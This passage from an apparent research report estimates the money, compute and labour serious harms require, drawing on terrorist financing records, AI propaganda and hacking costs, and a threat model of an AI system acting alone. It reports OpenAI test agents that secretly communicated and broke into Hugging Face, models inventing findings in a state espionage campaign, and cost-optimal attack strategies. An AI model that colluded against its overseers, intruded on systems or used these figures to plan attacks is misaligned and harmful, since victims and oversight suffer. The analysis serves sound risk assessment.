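| United States, September 2001 | $400,000 to $500,000 (9/11 Commission) | Nearly 3,000 deaths |
| Madrid, 2004 | About $66,000 (Clifford) or $120,000 (HeraldNet) | 191 deaths, and more than €22 million of damage (Clifford) |
| London, 2005 | Under £8,000 (House of Commons) | 52 deaths, and many hundreds of millions of pounds in wider costs (Rediff) |
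| WannaCry, 2017 | Not known | More than $4 billion in losses (Murphy and Stone) |

All five count as serious harms, and the September 2001 attacks were a catastrophe. The known costs were all within RAND's $1 million ceiling for a criminal syndicate.

People often cite three other attacks as cheap: the Mirai botnet of 2016, a network of hijacked household devices that knocked websites offline; NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017; and Ukraine's drone strike on Russian airfields in June 2025. The table omits them because nobody seems to have published an account of the attackers' spending comparable to the 9/11 Commission's. The price of a drone, for instance, is a poor guide to the cost of the operation that got it to the airfield.

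### Forty cells in Europe

Famous attacks are a poor sample. Oftedal (2015), in *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, started instead from the terrorism researcher Petter Nesser's lists of 123 jihadist plots by 110 cells in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Most of these plots did little or no harm. She kept the 49 best-documented plots, by 40 cells, each with a known perpetrator, an identified target and solid evidence such as bomb materials. She then looked for each cell's income and expenses in court documents and press reports.

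| Estimated cost | Cells |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because police stopped the plot first | 3 |
| Under $100 | 3 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 4 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 20 |
| $10,000 to $20,000 | 5 |
| Over $20,000 | 3 |
| Not possible to estimate | 2 |

Three quarters of the cells spent less than $10,000. The three that spent more than $20,000 were the Madrid bombers, a group that planned to attack a Christmas market in Strasbourg in 2000, and an Algerian network that carried out bombings in France in 1995 and 1996. The estimates include travel, training, weapons and rented premises but not the members' ordinary living costs. For plots that police interrupted, the estimates cover only what the cell had spent by then, so the finished attacks would have cost more.

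Most cells (58%) used members' own wages, savings or welfare payments. Theft and robbery brought in money for 28% of the cells and illegal trade for 28%, with some overlap. About a quarter had support from an international organisation such as al-Qaeda, though Oftedal counted some of these because of their close links, without direct evidence of a payment. Nearly half of the cells paid for everything themselves. None did so before 2002, compared with 61% from 2008 onwards, though she warns that the numbers in each period are small.

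Although these plots were cheap, almost a third of the cells had trouble finding the money. One man said he agreed to carry a bomb to Britain only because al-Qaeda paid for his ticket. Members of another cell could not afford to travel to Afghanistan for training. Oftedal acknowledges that some plotters may have claimed poverty as an excuse. She also cites two cases from outside her sample: the 1993 World Trade Center bombers, who did less damage than they wanted partly because they lacked money, and the Indonesian group Jemaah Islamiyah, which dropped several plans, including larger attacks in Manila, for lack of funds.

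These cases support the view that resources are a barrier, which otherwise depends heavily on the argument that great harms are rare. But the barrier they show is low. A few thousand dollars is a lot for a student or an unemployed man, but very little for an AI system that could earn anything close to METR's estimate of email fraud revenue.

### The attempts that failed

In June 2007 a hospital doctor and an engineer tried to repeat something like the London attack. Their two car bombs in the West End did not go off, and the next day they drove a car into the terminal at Glasgow airport, where it caught fire but did not explode. One attacker died of his injuries, and nobody else at the airport was physically hurt. Oftedal puts the cost of the plot at £7,000 to £8,000, almost exactly what the 2005 bombers spent. The 2005 bombers killed 52 people, so the size of the budget can't explain why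 the 2007 plot killed nobody except an attacker.

Lists of cheap attacks are likely to include only the successful ones. Suppose an attempt costs $10,000 and one in fifty succeeds. Someone who studies the success will report that the harm cost $10,000, but all fifty attempts cost $500,000. If the success did $100 million of damage, the ratio of damage to cost looks like 10,000 to one, but it is 200 to one over all the attempts.

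The European record is close to this example. Oftedal gives no total for spending, but her brackets allow a rough estimate. If each cell spent the middle of its bracket, and the three most expensive spent $65,000 each (about Clifford's figure for Madrid), the 38 cells with known costs spent some $380,000, or an average of $10,000. Only the Madrid and London cells killed dozens of people, so total spending came to about $190,000 for each such attack. Among all 110 cells on Nesser's lists, one in 55 succeeded. If those cells also averaged $10,000, the cost per success was about $550,000.

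The last figure is uncertain. The 70 cells that Oftedal left out were mostly less advanced and probably spent less. Several cells wanted to kill one person, such as a Danish cartoonist or a British member of parliament, and counting them as failed massacres makes the odds look worse than they were. On the other hand, plots that nobody discovered are missing. The figure also excludes the Paris attacks of November 2015, which killed 130 people, because the period it covers ends two years earlier.

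Cells with more money were not more likely to carry out their plans. Of the cells that paid for everything themselves, 53% launched their attacks, compared with 21% of those with outside support, which usually spent more. Oftedal thinks the self-financed cells launched attacks more often because they were small, chose simple plans and had no financial links to known terrorists. She had few cases and could not separate these causes, so it would be rash to conclude that outside money makes an attack less likely. Launching an attack also does not necessarily cause serious harm. Her percentages imply that about fourteen cells launched attacks, and twelve of them killed far fewer people than the Madrid and London bombers.

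The groups behind the two deadliest plots with detailed accounts had money left over. Just before their flights, the September 2001 hijackers sent about $26,000 back to al-Qaeda and tried to return another $10,000. According to Clifford, the Madrid cell held cash and drugs worth up to €1.5 million in reserve, more than 25 times what it had spent. Neither group seems to have lacked anything a larger budget would have bought, at least by the end. These harms were not resource-gated for the people who caused them, by the earlier test of whether ten times the budget would have made success much more likely.

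### Costs that somebody else paid

The 9/11 Commission's figure for the cost of the plot excludes the camps in Afghanistan where al-Qaeda selected and trained the hijackers. The Commission's staff left out the camps because they existed independently of the plot. The staff accepted that the extra cost of training these particular men was part of the plot's cost, but thought any estimate of it "would be little more than a guess".

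The omission could be large. OODA Loop's *Al Qaeda Finances Down, Panel Says* (2004) reports the Commission's finding that al-Qaeda's annual budget was about $30 million before the attacks. The plot took roughly two years, so counting everything al-Qaeda spent in that time would raise the plot's cost from about $500,000 to $60 million. That is certainly too much, because the budget also supported the Taliban government and paid for unrelated activities. Oftedal mentions a rule of thumb that attacks account for about a tenth of a terrorist organisation's spending, which would put the full cost at $4 million to $5 million. After 2001 the budget fell to as little as a few million dollars a year, but al-Qaeda's capabilities did not fall as much, which also suggests that much of the $30 million was not necessary for attacks.

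Joshua Prober, writing for the Washington Institute, an American think tank, made the same objection to the United Nations' estimates, which put the cost of every attack on its list between $10,000 and $50,000. The 1998 bombing of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania was listed at $50,000. Trial evidence showed that one cell member had spent $6,000 on training alone. The two cells had more than ten members, so if ten of them had spent as much, training would have cost more than the United Nations' figure for the entire operation. Prober doubts that they all did, but al-Qaeda had also set up businesses in Nairobi five years earlier, rented two large houses, bribed border officials, and bought satellite phones at $80,000 each.

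Unpaid labour also subsidises attacks, even those by groups without an organisation behind them. Two of the London bombers had left their jobs and worked on the plot more or less full time for about five months. At an illustrative wage of £1,500 a month, their combined time was worth £15,000, nearly twice the official cost of the attack. According to the official account, somebody with experience had probably advised the group too. Oftedal describes European cells as "free-riding" on training camps and propaganda that larger networks had paid for. The IRA had more than twenty years of practice when it spent £3,000 on the Bishopsgate bombing.

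Whether a subsidy should count towards R depends on who else could get it. A training camp or an organisation's trust can't be copied, so an attacker without them would have to build substitutes and pay the higher price. WannaCry and NotPetya both spread with the help of a tool that the National Security Agency is widely believed to have built, and that an anonymous group put online a few weeks before WannaCry. Its developer had already paid the fixed cost, and anybody with enough skill could then use it for nothing, so the subsidised price is the right one for a leaked tool. Mirai's subsidy came from the owners of the hijacked devices, who paid for the hardware and the electricity.

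The free help that attackers get from leaked tools and weak defences can also disappear. A copy of WannaCry would do much less damage today because firms have had years to install the patch that blocks the leaked tool it used. Some physical attacks would be harder to repeat too. Airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors after 2001, and police put a security cordon round the City of London after the Bishopsgate bombing. A plot with the $500,000 budget of the September 2001 attacks would almost certainly not achieve the same result now.

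### What counts as damage

Estimates of the damage are no firmer than estimates of what the attack cost. According to HeraldNet, the Madrid indictment put material damage and civil liability at about €22 million. Expatica's *EUR 140m to pay for cost of Madrid attacks* (2004) reports that the Spanish government released €140 million for the costs of the bombings, including at least €40 million to compensate the families of the dead, at a minimum of €209,213 per victim.

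| What is counted | Amount | Ratio to a cost of €54,271 |
|---|---|---|
| Material damage and civil liability, in the indictment | €22 million | 405 to 1 |
| The government's compensation to families, at least | €40 million | 737 to 1 |
| Everything the government released | €140 million | 2,580 to 1 |

Because estimates of both cost and damage vary, the ratio of damage to cost ranges from about 220 to one, using the lowest damage figure and HeraldNet's cost of $120,000, to about 17,000 to one, using the highest damage figure and the United Nations' cost of $10,000. Choosing among these estimates can support either the claim that terrorism is cheap or the claim that its cheapness is a myth.

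These sums include nothing for the lives lost except the compensation paid. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, and at that figure the deaths in Madrid alone would come to $1.9 billion. California's law avoids this problem by setting a separate threshold for deaths and injuries. The Madrid attack would pass it, although the material damage was a small fraction of a billion dollars.

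Wider counts of damage include the effects of other people's decisions, such as a tourist cancelling a trip to London after the bombing or a government going to war. Including the wars that followed September 2001 would make that ratio enormous, but the size of the military response depended far more on the American government than on how much al-Qaeda spent. An estimate of R should therefore use only the losses that the attack caused directly. The wider figure is more useful for judging how well a society absorbs a shock. Even when only direct losses count, the London bombings qualify as a serious harm because of their casualties.

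### The smallest budget that suffices

The London case refutes any general claim that serious harm takes a lot of money. Four men carried out the attack for about $14,000, and the official account found no sign that anybody else paid. Counting all the failures raises the average cost of a success to perhaps half a million dollars, but a well-off individual could still afford that, and an attack can succeed for less than the average. With the numbers in the worked example, an attacker who can pay for a single attempt has a 2% chance of success, one with $100,000 has about 18%, and one with $500,000 has about 64%. A developer who needs the probability of disaster to be far below 2% therefore can't rely on the attacker having less than $500,000.

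The calculation assumes that the attacker can keep trying, but for attacks of this kind, recruitment and secrecy are harder than raising money, and a larger budget does little to help with either. Fifty attempts by groups of four need two hundred people who are willing to kill, and in many cases to die, and most of them will end up dead or in prison. Later attempts would also be hard to keep secret after police had investigated the earlier ones.

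The ratios also can't be used to predict what a larger budget would do. If £3,000 did £1 billion of damage at Bishopsgate, that doesn't mean £30,000 would do £10 billion. The damage depended on what stood near the bomb, and most bombs at that price did nothing comparable. Another attacker with the same budget could get a result anywhere between those of the Glasgow and Madrid attacks.

For an AI system, the relevant sum is R(s, a), the least that suffices given its skill, its access and whoever works with it. If committed people already work with the system, R may be $14,000 or less, which they can probably pay from wages and loans, as most of the European cells did. In that case, the acquisition-based claim offers no protection. If the system is on its own, it has to recruit people, and it may fail even with a million dollars to offer, because the bombers in these cases were not working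 for pay. Russian intelligence found people willing to leave pigs' heads outside mosques, but nothing suggests that the same people would have carried bombs for ten times the money.

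## AI inference costs against human wages

Wages were the largest expense for the Internet Research Agency and for the ransomware group that Murray and colleagues modelled. If an AI system did the same work, the operators would pay the cost of running the model, called the inference cost, instead of wages. On many tasks the inference cost is now a small fraction of the wage. The total cost of an operation falls by much less, because people still do part of the work.

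### The price of a propaganda post

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) calculates when a propagandist would save money by using a language model to write short social media posts. A worker who earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour costs w/L dollars per post. Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour from Russian job advertisements and press reports. Staff who ran Twitter accounts for the Internet Research Agency wrote five or six posts an hour, while a later Russian group, Cyber Front Z, expected 20 to 25 comments an hour. These ranges give a cost of $0.06 to $1.91 per human-written post, with a mean of $0.44.

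A post is about 40 tokens long, and generating one cost $0.0024 with the most expensive commercial model of the time. Musser allowed for a cost up to ten times as high for propagandists who ran a model on their own machines. If nobody checks the posts, using a model is always cheaper than paying people to write them.

Musser expected most propagandists to keep a person to check each draft. Let α be how many times faster a person can review a draft than write a post, IC the inference cost of a draft, and p the share of drafts that are good enough to use. Then a usable post costs

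(w/(αL) + IC) / p

and the model saves money whenever this is less than w/L. Since IC is small, the condition is roughly α > 1/p. If only one draft in four is usable, for example, reviewing has to be more than four times as fast as writing.

Suppose reviewing a draft costs a fifth as much as writing a post by hand (α = 5), generating a draft costs $0.01 (IC), and half of drafts are usable (p = 0.5). A human-written post costs $0.44, so reviewing a draft costs $0.088. Each usable post takes two drafts on average, so it costs about $0.20, or about 55% less than a human-written one.

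Musser repeated the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of values, drawing α from between 2 and 10. On average, the model began to save money when 25% of its drafts were usable, and this threshold was between 12% and 51% in 95% of the combinations. With 75% usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. The range for α is the weakest input because it comes from studies of programmers who used AI to write code.

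### The same sum at current prices

The prices in Musser's model are out of date. In early 2026 Anthropic's list price for output from its Opus 4.6 model was $25 per million tokens, so a 40-token post cost $0.001. But many newer models generate reasoning tokens before they answer, and the customer pays for those too. The table uses the wage, α and p from the worked example and changes only the inference cost.

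| Assumption | Inference cost per draft | Cost per usable post | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example with Musser's prices | $0.01 | $0.196 | 55% |
| 40 tokens at $25 per million | $0.001 | $0.178 | 60% |
| 1,000 tokens at $25 per million | $0.025 | $0.226 | 49% |
| Free tokens | $0 | $0.176 | 60% |

Cheaper tokens therefore hardly matter while a person reviews every draft. What matters is whether the propagandist can do without the reviewer.

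The Social Design Agency seems not to have had people review the 33.9 million comments it claimed in early 2024. Reviewing them at 75 drafts an hour (five times Musser's middle value for L) would have taken more than 450 people, and the firm had eight commentators. Without review, the comments would cost about $34,000 at $0.001 each, compared with about $15 million for human writers at Musser's average.

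Companies that sell access to a model can detect propagandists and close their accounts. Musser assumed that each closure takes up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, which costs the propagandist $6.84 on average. If the company detects a share λ of all drafts, and a share p of drafts are usable, this adds $6.84λ/p to the cost of a usable post. In the worked example, detecting about 1.8% of drafts would cancel the saving.

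However, a propagandist who has been caught can switch to an open model, which anybody can download and run unobserved. If the commercial model produced usable posts 75% of the time and an open one 70%, monitoring could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign. In Musser's example, a propagandist would recover the $600 fixed cost of adapting an open model after about 130,000 posts, but would need about 410 million posts to recover the $4.6 million cost of training a new one.

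The model covers only the cost of writing. Musser points out that running a large network of fake accounts may cost more than writing the posts. The model also doesn't measure whether readers believe the posts, and the Russian campaign of 2016 seems to have been limited more by a lack of audience and trust than by a lack of posts.

### What persuasion costs

AI might also persuade better than the people it replaces. Musser cites research in which articles by GPT-3, a model from 2020, changed readers' opinions on sensitive political questions. After light editing, the articles were more persuasive than real propaganda articles.

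Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than survey answers because the donor gives something up.

The cost of an effect is the cost of a conversation divided by what the conversation achieves. Suppose that a canvasser earns $20 an hour and talks to each person for ten minutes, which costs $3.33, and that an AI uses 5,000 tokens per conversation, which costs about $0.13. If the AI also raises three times as much money per conversation, each dollar it raises costs about one-eightieth as much as a dollar the canvasser raises.

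Researchers recruit the participants in a trial, but a covert operation has to find its own audience. If it paid $2.75 a click to reach people online, as the Social Design Agency did, a conversation would cost $6.08 with the canvasser and $2.88 with the AI. The AI would then be only about six times cheaper for the same effect, and nearly all of its cost would be advertising. This assumes that everyone who clicks is willing to talk. Persuading somebody to donate may also be easier than changing their vote.

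### Exploits for known flaws

An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. When a software maker repairs a flaw, attackers can study the repair and write an exploit for machines that haven't yet received it. This has usually taken skilled people a long time. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit.

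Anthropic gave several of its models 21 flaws in the core of Microsoft Windows that had become public in January and February 2026. Mythos Preview made working exploits for eight of them at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. The slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Crashing the machine, which is easier than taking control of it, worked for 18 of the 21 flaws and cost about $2,200 in total.

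A specialist paid $100 an hour costs about $8,000 for two weeks and $17,000 for a month. If an exploit took that much work, a specialist would have cost four to nine times as much as Mythos Preview. The true ratio could be smaller, because a flaw that took a month to exploit may not have taken a month of full-time work.

The cost per success also depends on whether the $15,700 includes failed attempts. The team made three attempts on each flaw, so if the total includes failures, the 63 attempts cost about $250 each. If it covers only the successful attempts, the expected cost per success is higher than $2,000.

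None of the other models produced a working Windows exploit, so an attacker who could use only those models would still have had to pay a specialist. Carlini and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested models on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment. If an attempt cost the same with both models, the cost per success fell about ninetyfold without any change in token prices.

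### Tests with a spending limit

Tests that cap spending show what AI agents can do for small sums. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) gave agents three attempts at each of 39 hacking-competition challenges, with a limit of $2.10 per attempt.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Attempts that the model refused | Cost per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 6% | $0.39 |
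| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 0% | $0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 9% | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 4% | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 33% | $0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 91% | $0.14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 100% | No successes |

Kassianik and colleagues publish costs, such as $1.16 for GPT-5.5, that are three times those in the last column, apparently because they divide the cost of all three rounds by the average number of challenges solved in one round.

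The two lowest-ranked models failed because they refused the work, so their results are weak evidence of their skill. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open model, refused nothing, came second, and cost about the same as the better commercial models. For this kind of task, an attacker refused by a commercial model can switch to another model at little extra cost.

Additional successes cost more as the spending limit rises. With a limit of $0.80, DeepSeek's model would have succeeded in 76.1% of attempts, at $0.34 per success. Raising the limit to $2.10 added about twelve successes at roughly $1.50 each. On separate tasks, in which the agents investigated break-ins as defenders, doubling the same model's limit raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. These costs exclude the time analysts would spend reviewing an agent's findings.

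In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on its own set of security tasks by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of 5.4 points per doubling.

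If g is the gain per doubling and each attempt uses its whole budget, the cost per success is lowest where

p = g / ln 2

In AISI's example, this is a success rate of about 7.8%, with a budget of 2.9 million tokens. Each success then uses about 37 million tokens, compared with 167 million at the larger budget. An attacker with thousands of possible victims would do best to make many short attempts, even though more than nine in ten would fail. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by the security company Irregular, argues that cost per success matters most for this kind of attacker. Short attempts don't work on every task, however. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

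### A simulated network attack

AISI has also tested models on a whole attack, the 32-step break-in mentioned earlier, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens each, and got through 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed it in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

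AISI gives the budget for these runs in tokens, so their cost in dollars is an estimate. On the separate tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Doubling these figures for a limit of 100 million tokens gives an average of about $20 and an upper limit of $120. Mythos Preview may cost several times more per token than the models in those tests, so Anthropic's figure of $250 per attempt on Windows flaws is a more cautious estimate.

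If the human always succeeds, the AI is cheaper than human labour when a run costs less than p × 20 × the hourly wage. The table uses two wages from earlier examples, $100 an hour and about $15 an hour. The second is based on the $30,000 a year that Murray and colleagues give for an expert in Russia.

| Runs completed | Price at which the AI matches an expert on $100 an hour | Price at which it matches an expert on $15 an hour |
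|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 | $600 | $90 |
| 6 in 10 | $1,200 | $180 |

Mythos Preview was therefore probably much cheaper than an expert paid American rates, but it may have been no cheaper than one paid Russian rates. An attacker who can't find or trust such an expert might still prefer the model. Using a model to write propaganda likewise saves little per post, because the writers Musser considers earn so little.

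### Prepared conditions and self-graded tests

Tests of this kind start partway through an attack. In AISI's simulated network, the model already had access and faced no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has gained access to them.

Anthropic's Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine, and its Firefox tests used one component of the browser. The researchers also prepared the test machines, the software tools and the material the models worked from. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection also take time and money.

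Estimates by Rodriguez and colleagues show roughly how much those steps matter. The average attack on their list, excluding the final phase of SolarWinds, would cost roughly $330,000 to repeat, including $207,000 to build the tools. If an AI built all the tools for a total of $2,000, which is a generous assumption, the attack would still cost about $125,000. Making the tools a hundred times cheaper would therefore make the whole attack less than three times cheaper.

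Many of the cheapest results also come from companies that sell the product. Anthropic designed and graded its own tests, although its graders checked by machine that an exploit gave control. AISI's results, which don't depend on Anthropic's grading, also show a large improvement. flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) advises firms not to pay extra for Mythos until somebody independent has verified the claims. It also reports that cheaper public models made eight findings for $0.75, two of which matched flaws that Anthropic had showcased. If that is right, Anthropic has overstated its model's advantage, but finding flaws costs attackers even less than Anthropic's figures suggest.

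*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI agent regularly received a summary of the possible lines of attack. With the summaries, its success rate rose from 20.0% to 42.9%, and the cost per success fell from $0.32 to $0.12. The result leaves much open because the team came mostly from a security company, Alias Robotics, and the experiment had only 44 runs against a single target, a flaw that had been public since 2014. Elsewhere in the paper, the team claims much larger improvements, with a success rate 3.21 times higher and a 96% cut in the cost per finding.

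### The people who remain

People still have to check AI output when a machine can't. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025), a review of AI in authorised break-in tests, concludes that models compare well with human testers on cost but give inconsistent results. In one example, a researcher ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on part of the Linux operating system, and eight runs correctly identified a previously unknown flaw. If a specialist on $100 an hour spent half an hour on each run's output, separating those eight from the rest would cost $5,000.

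Model output needs less human checking as models improve. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports by hand and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. A program can check whether an exploit has crashed a machine or taken control of it, but propagandists have no comparable way to check whether a post is convincing.

The best-known real case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 and attributed to a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed the Chinese state sponsored. The group used Anthropic's Claude model against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in.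 They also had to check Claude's results, because it exaggerated some findings and invented others.

These percentages leave out the fixed costs of the system that directed Claude, which the group had already built. Anthropic made the estimate itself, and it is unclear how anyone would measure a share of the "work" in a break-in. But if people still do 10% to 20% of the labour, the wage bill can fall at most five- to tenfold, even if tokens are free.

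Murray and colleagues model a ten-person ransomware group that spends $1,500 in wages on each attempt. If AI did 80% to 90% of the work, wages would fall to between $150 and $300 per attempt. Tokens would add $250, the figure from Anthropic's Windows tests, bringing the total to between $400 and $550, about a third of the original cost.

The effect on the number of people is larger. The group was limited by staff time, so the same ten people could make 1,000 to 2,000 attempts a year instead of 200. If the chance of success and the average loss stayed the same, they would cause $51 million to $102 million of losses. Causing a billion dollars of losses would then take 10 to 20 such groups, or 100 to 200 people instead of nearly 1,000. Wages and tokens would cost $8 million to $11 million, compared with $29 million for wages alone before.

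The risk of arrest might hold the groups back, as that study's estimates suggested, and they might run out of suitable victims. But recruiting 150 criminals without the police noticing is much easier than recruiting a thousand.

An AI system acting alone would pay no wages, but no human would catch its mistakes. GTG-1002's operators could discard the results that Claude had invented. A system without operators would have to detect such errors itself, and acting on any it missed would lower p and might alert the victim.

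## How much compute a whole campaign would need

One attempt at a break-in may cost about $250 in tokens. A system working without human operators would make many attempts, and it would also use tokens to look for targets and check its own results. The compute bill for a campaign is

cost = agents × hours × tokens per hour × price per token

### A hundred agents for a month

Few organisations publish how many tokens their agents use. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burns through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* describes a bill posted by Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source project OpenClaw. In 30 days, three people supervised about 100 AI coding agents, which used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests. This cost $1,305,088.81, which was paid by OpenAI, Steinberger's employer. The agents did harmless work, such as reviewing code and looking for security flaws, but it resembles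 much of the labour in a cyber campaign.

The agents ran continuously, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, so each one used about 8.4 million tokens an hour, at a cost of $18. Token use was this high because an agent usually resends its working history with every request, and the average request here was about 79,000 tokens. Steinberger also paid extra for speed. The Decoder's *For $1.3 million a month, OpenClaw founder Peter Steinberger runs 100 AI* quotes him as saying that turning off "Fast Mode" would cut the bill by 70%. That would lower the price from $2.16 to $0.65 per million tokens.

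The high case below is Steinberger's actual bill. The middle case removes Fast Mode, and the low case also assumes that each agent works only eight hours a day.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hours per agent | 240 | 720 | 720 |
| Tokens per agent per hour | 8.4 million | 8.4 million | 8.4 million |
| Price per million tokens | $0.65 | $0.65 | $2.16 |
| Total | $130,000 | $390,000 | $1.3 million |

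Two other figures suggest that these estimates are reasonable. The low case costs $1,300 per agent, and the programmer Willison, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, puts his heavy use of coding agents at about $1,000 a month with each of two companies. For the middle case, Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* gives the list price of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, the month would cost about $450,000 if 95% of the tokens were repeated text billed at a tenth of the input price, 4% were new input and 1% were output.

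RAND's $1 million ceiling for OC3 would pay for the middle case for two and a half months, and the $10,000 ceiling for OC2 would pay for two or three agents for a month. A hundred agents may be too few for a serious harm made up of separate thefts. The earlier ransomware estimate implies about 20,000 attempts for a billion dollars of losses. At $250 in tokens per attempt, that would cost $5 million, as much as the middle case would spend in 13 months.

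### The same work on rented processors

An attacker can avoid AI companies by running an open-weight model on rented graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent 3 million GPU-hours investigating a security incident. Three infrastructure experts valued this at between $4 million on older H100 chips and $15 million on newer Blackwell chips. These figures suggest a rent of about $1.33 to $5 per GPU-hour.

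Forlini also cites a report that OpenAI makes a 70% margin on its computing. If that means that 30 cents of each dollar a customer pays covers the compute, the middle case includes about $117,000 of compute. At the experts' rates, that would buy 88,000 hours on the older chips or 23,000 on the newer ones, so the campaign would need roughly 120 older GPUs or 33 newer ones for the month. These would fit in 5 to 16 servers of eight GPUs each.

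This assumes that the open model needs about as much computing for the job as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It may, since DeepSeek's open model cost about the same per success in the hacking tests by Kassianik and colleagues. The margin is less certain, and if there were none, the campaign would need between 110 and 410 GPUs. A small customer would also pay more per hour than OpenAI does, and would have to set up software that stores the agents' repeated text so that the chips don't reprocess it. An operator who did this badly could need several times as many GPUs.

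### Stolen credits

An attacker can also use someone else's compute. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. An API key is a code that identifies a customer's software to an AI company. METR (2026) reported that the attackers used about $600,000 of credits on publicly available models over three weeks. The models' developer had given METR the credits for free.

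That is about $29,000 a day, which would pay for about 220 agents running day and night at the middle case's price, or about 65 at Steinberger's Fast Mode price. The three weeks of use came to 60% of the budget RAND gives for an OC3 operation and 60 times its budget for OC2. A year at the same rate would come to $10.4 million, just above the ceiling for OC4. The theft itself probably cost very little, because a software fault had left the researcher's machine, which held the key, open to the internet for several days. METR does not say what the thieves did with the tokens, and they may have resold them.

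In a smaller case, a stolen Google API key cost three developers in Mexico about $82,000 in two days, when they normally paid about $180 a month (Maruccia, *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*).

These thefts weaken any resource claim that a developer states in dollars. A thief with a good key doesn't need $390,000, only the skill or luck to find the key. At least until the owner cancels the key, this kind of attacker's compute depends on access rather than money.

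### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The largest known attack by AI agents took place in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

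Neither METR nor OpenAI seems to have published the number of tokens the agents used, and OpenAI withheld some quantities from METR's report as intellectual property. The attack began on 11 July, and many of the agents stopped on 12 July. If all 700 worked for two full days, they used 33,600 agent-hours, which at the rates in Steinberger's bill would cost roughly $180,000 without Fast Mode and $610,000 with it. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, because one of the models, an unreleased one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, may have used tokens at a very different rate.

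Both estimates are within an OC3 budget, though 700 agents are a much larger workforce than the ten people at that level. The agents also didn't have to obtain any of this money, because OpenAI supplied the compute for the test. A finding that its models could not earn or steal $600,000 would therefore have given no protection. The acquisition-based claim has to count the compute a developer gives its system as well as what the system could gather for itself.

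Investigating the attack probably took more compute than carrying it out. METR's small team used about $400,000 of free credits. Forlini's best guess for OpenAI's 3 million GPU-hours is $7 million, more than ten times the higher estimate for the attack. However, OpenAI may have used computing capacity it had already bought for research.

### Which way the price is moving

Inference is mostly a marginal cost, since every use needs new computing. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this makes it a lasting economic burden, whereas a company can spread the cost of training over many users. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly.

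Estimates of how quickly the price of running AI models falls depend on what the researchers hold constant. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the number of tokens that models used on standard tests by the lowest price per token available at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both can happen at once because small improvements on the best results take a lot of extra computing. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as many, the best result costs ten times as much as before.

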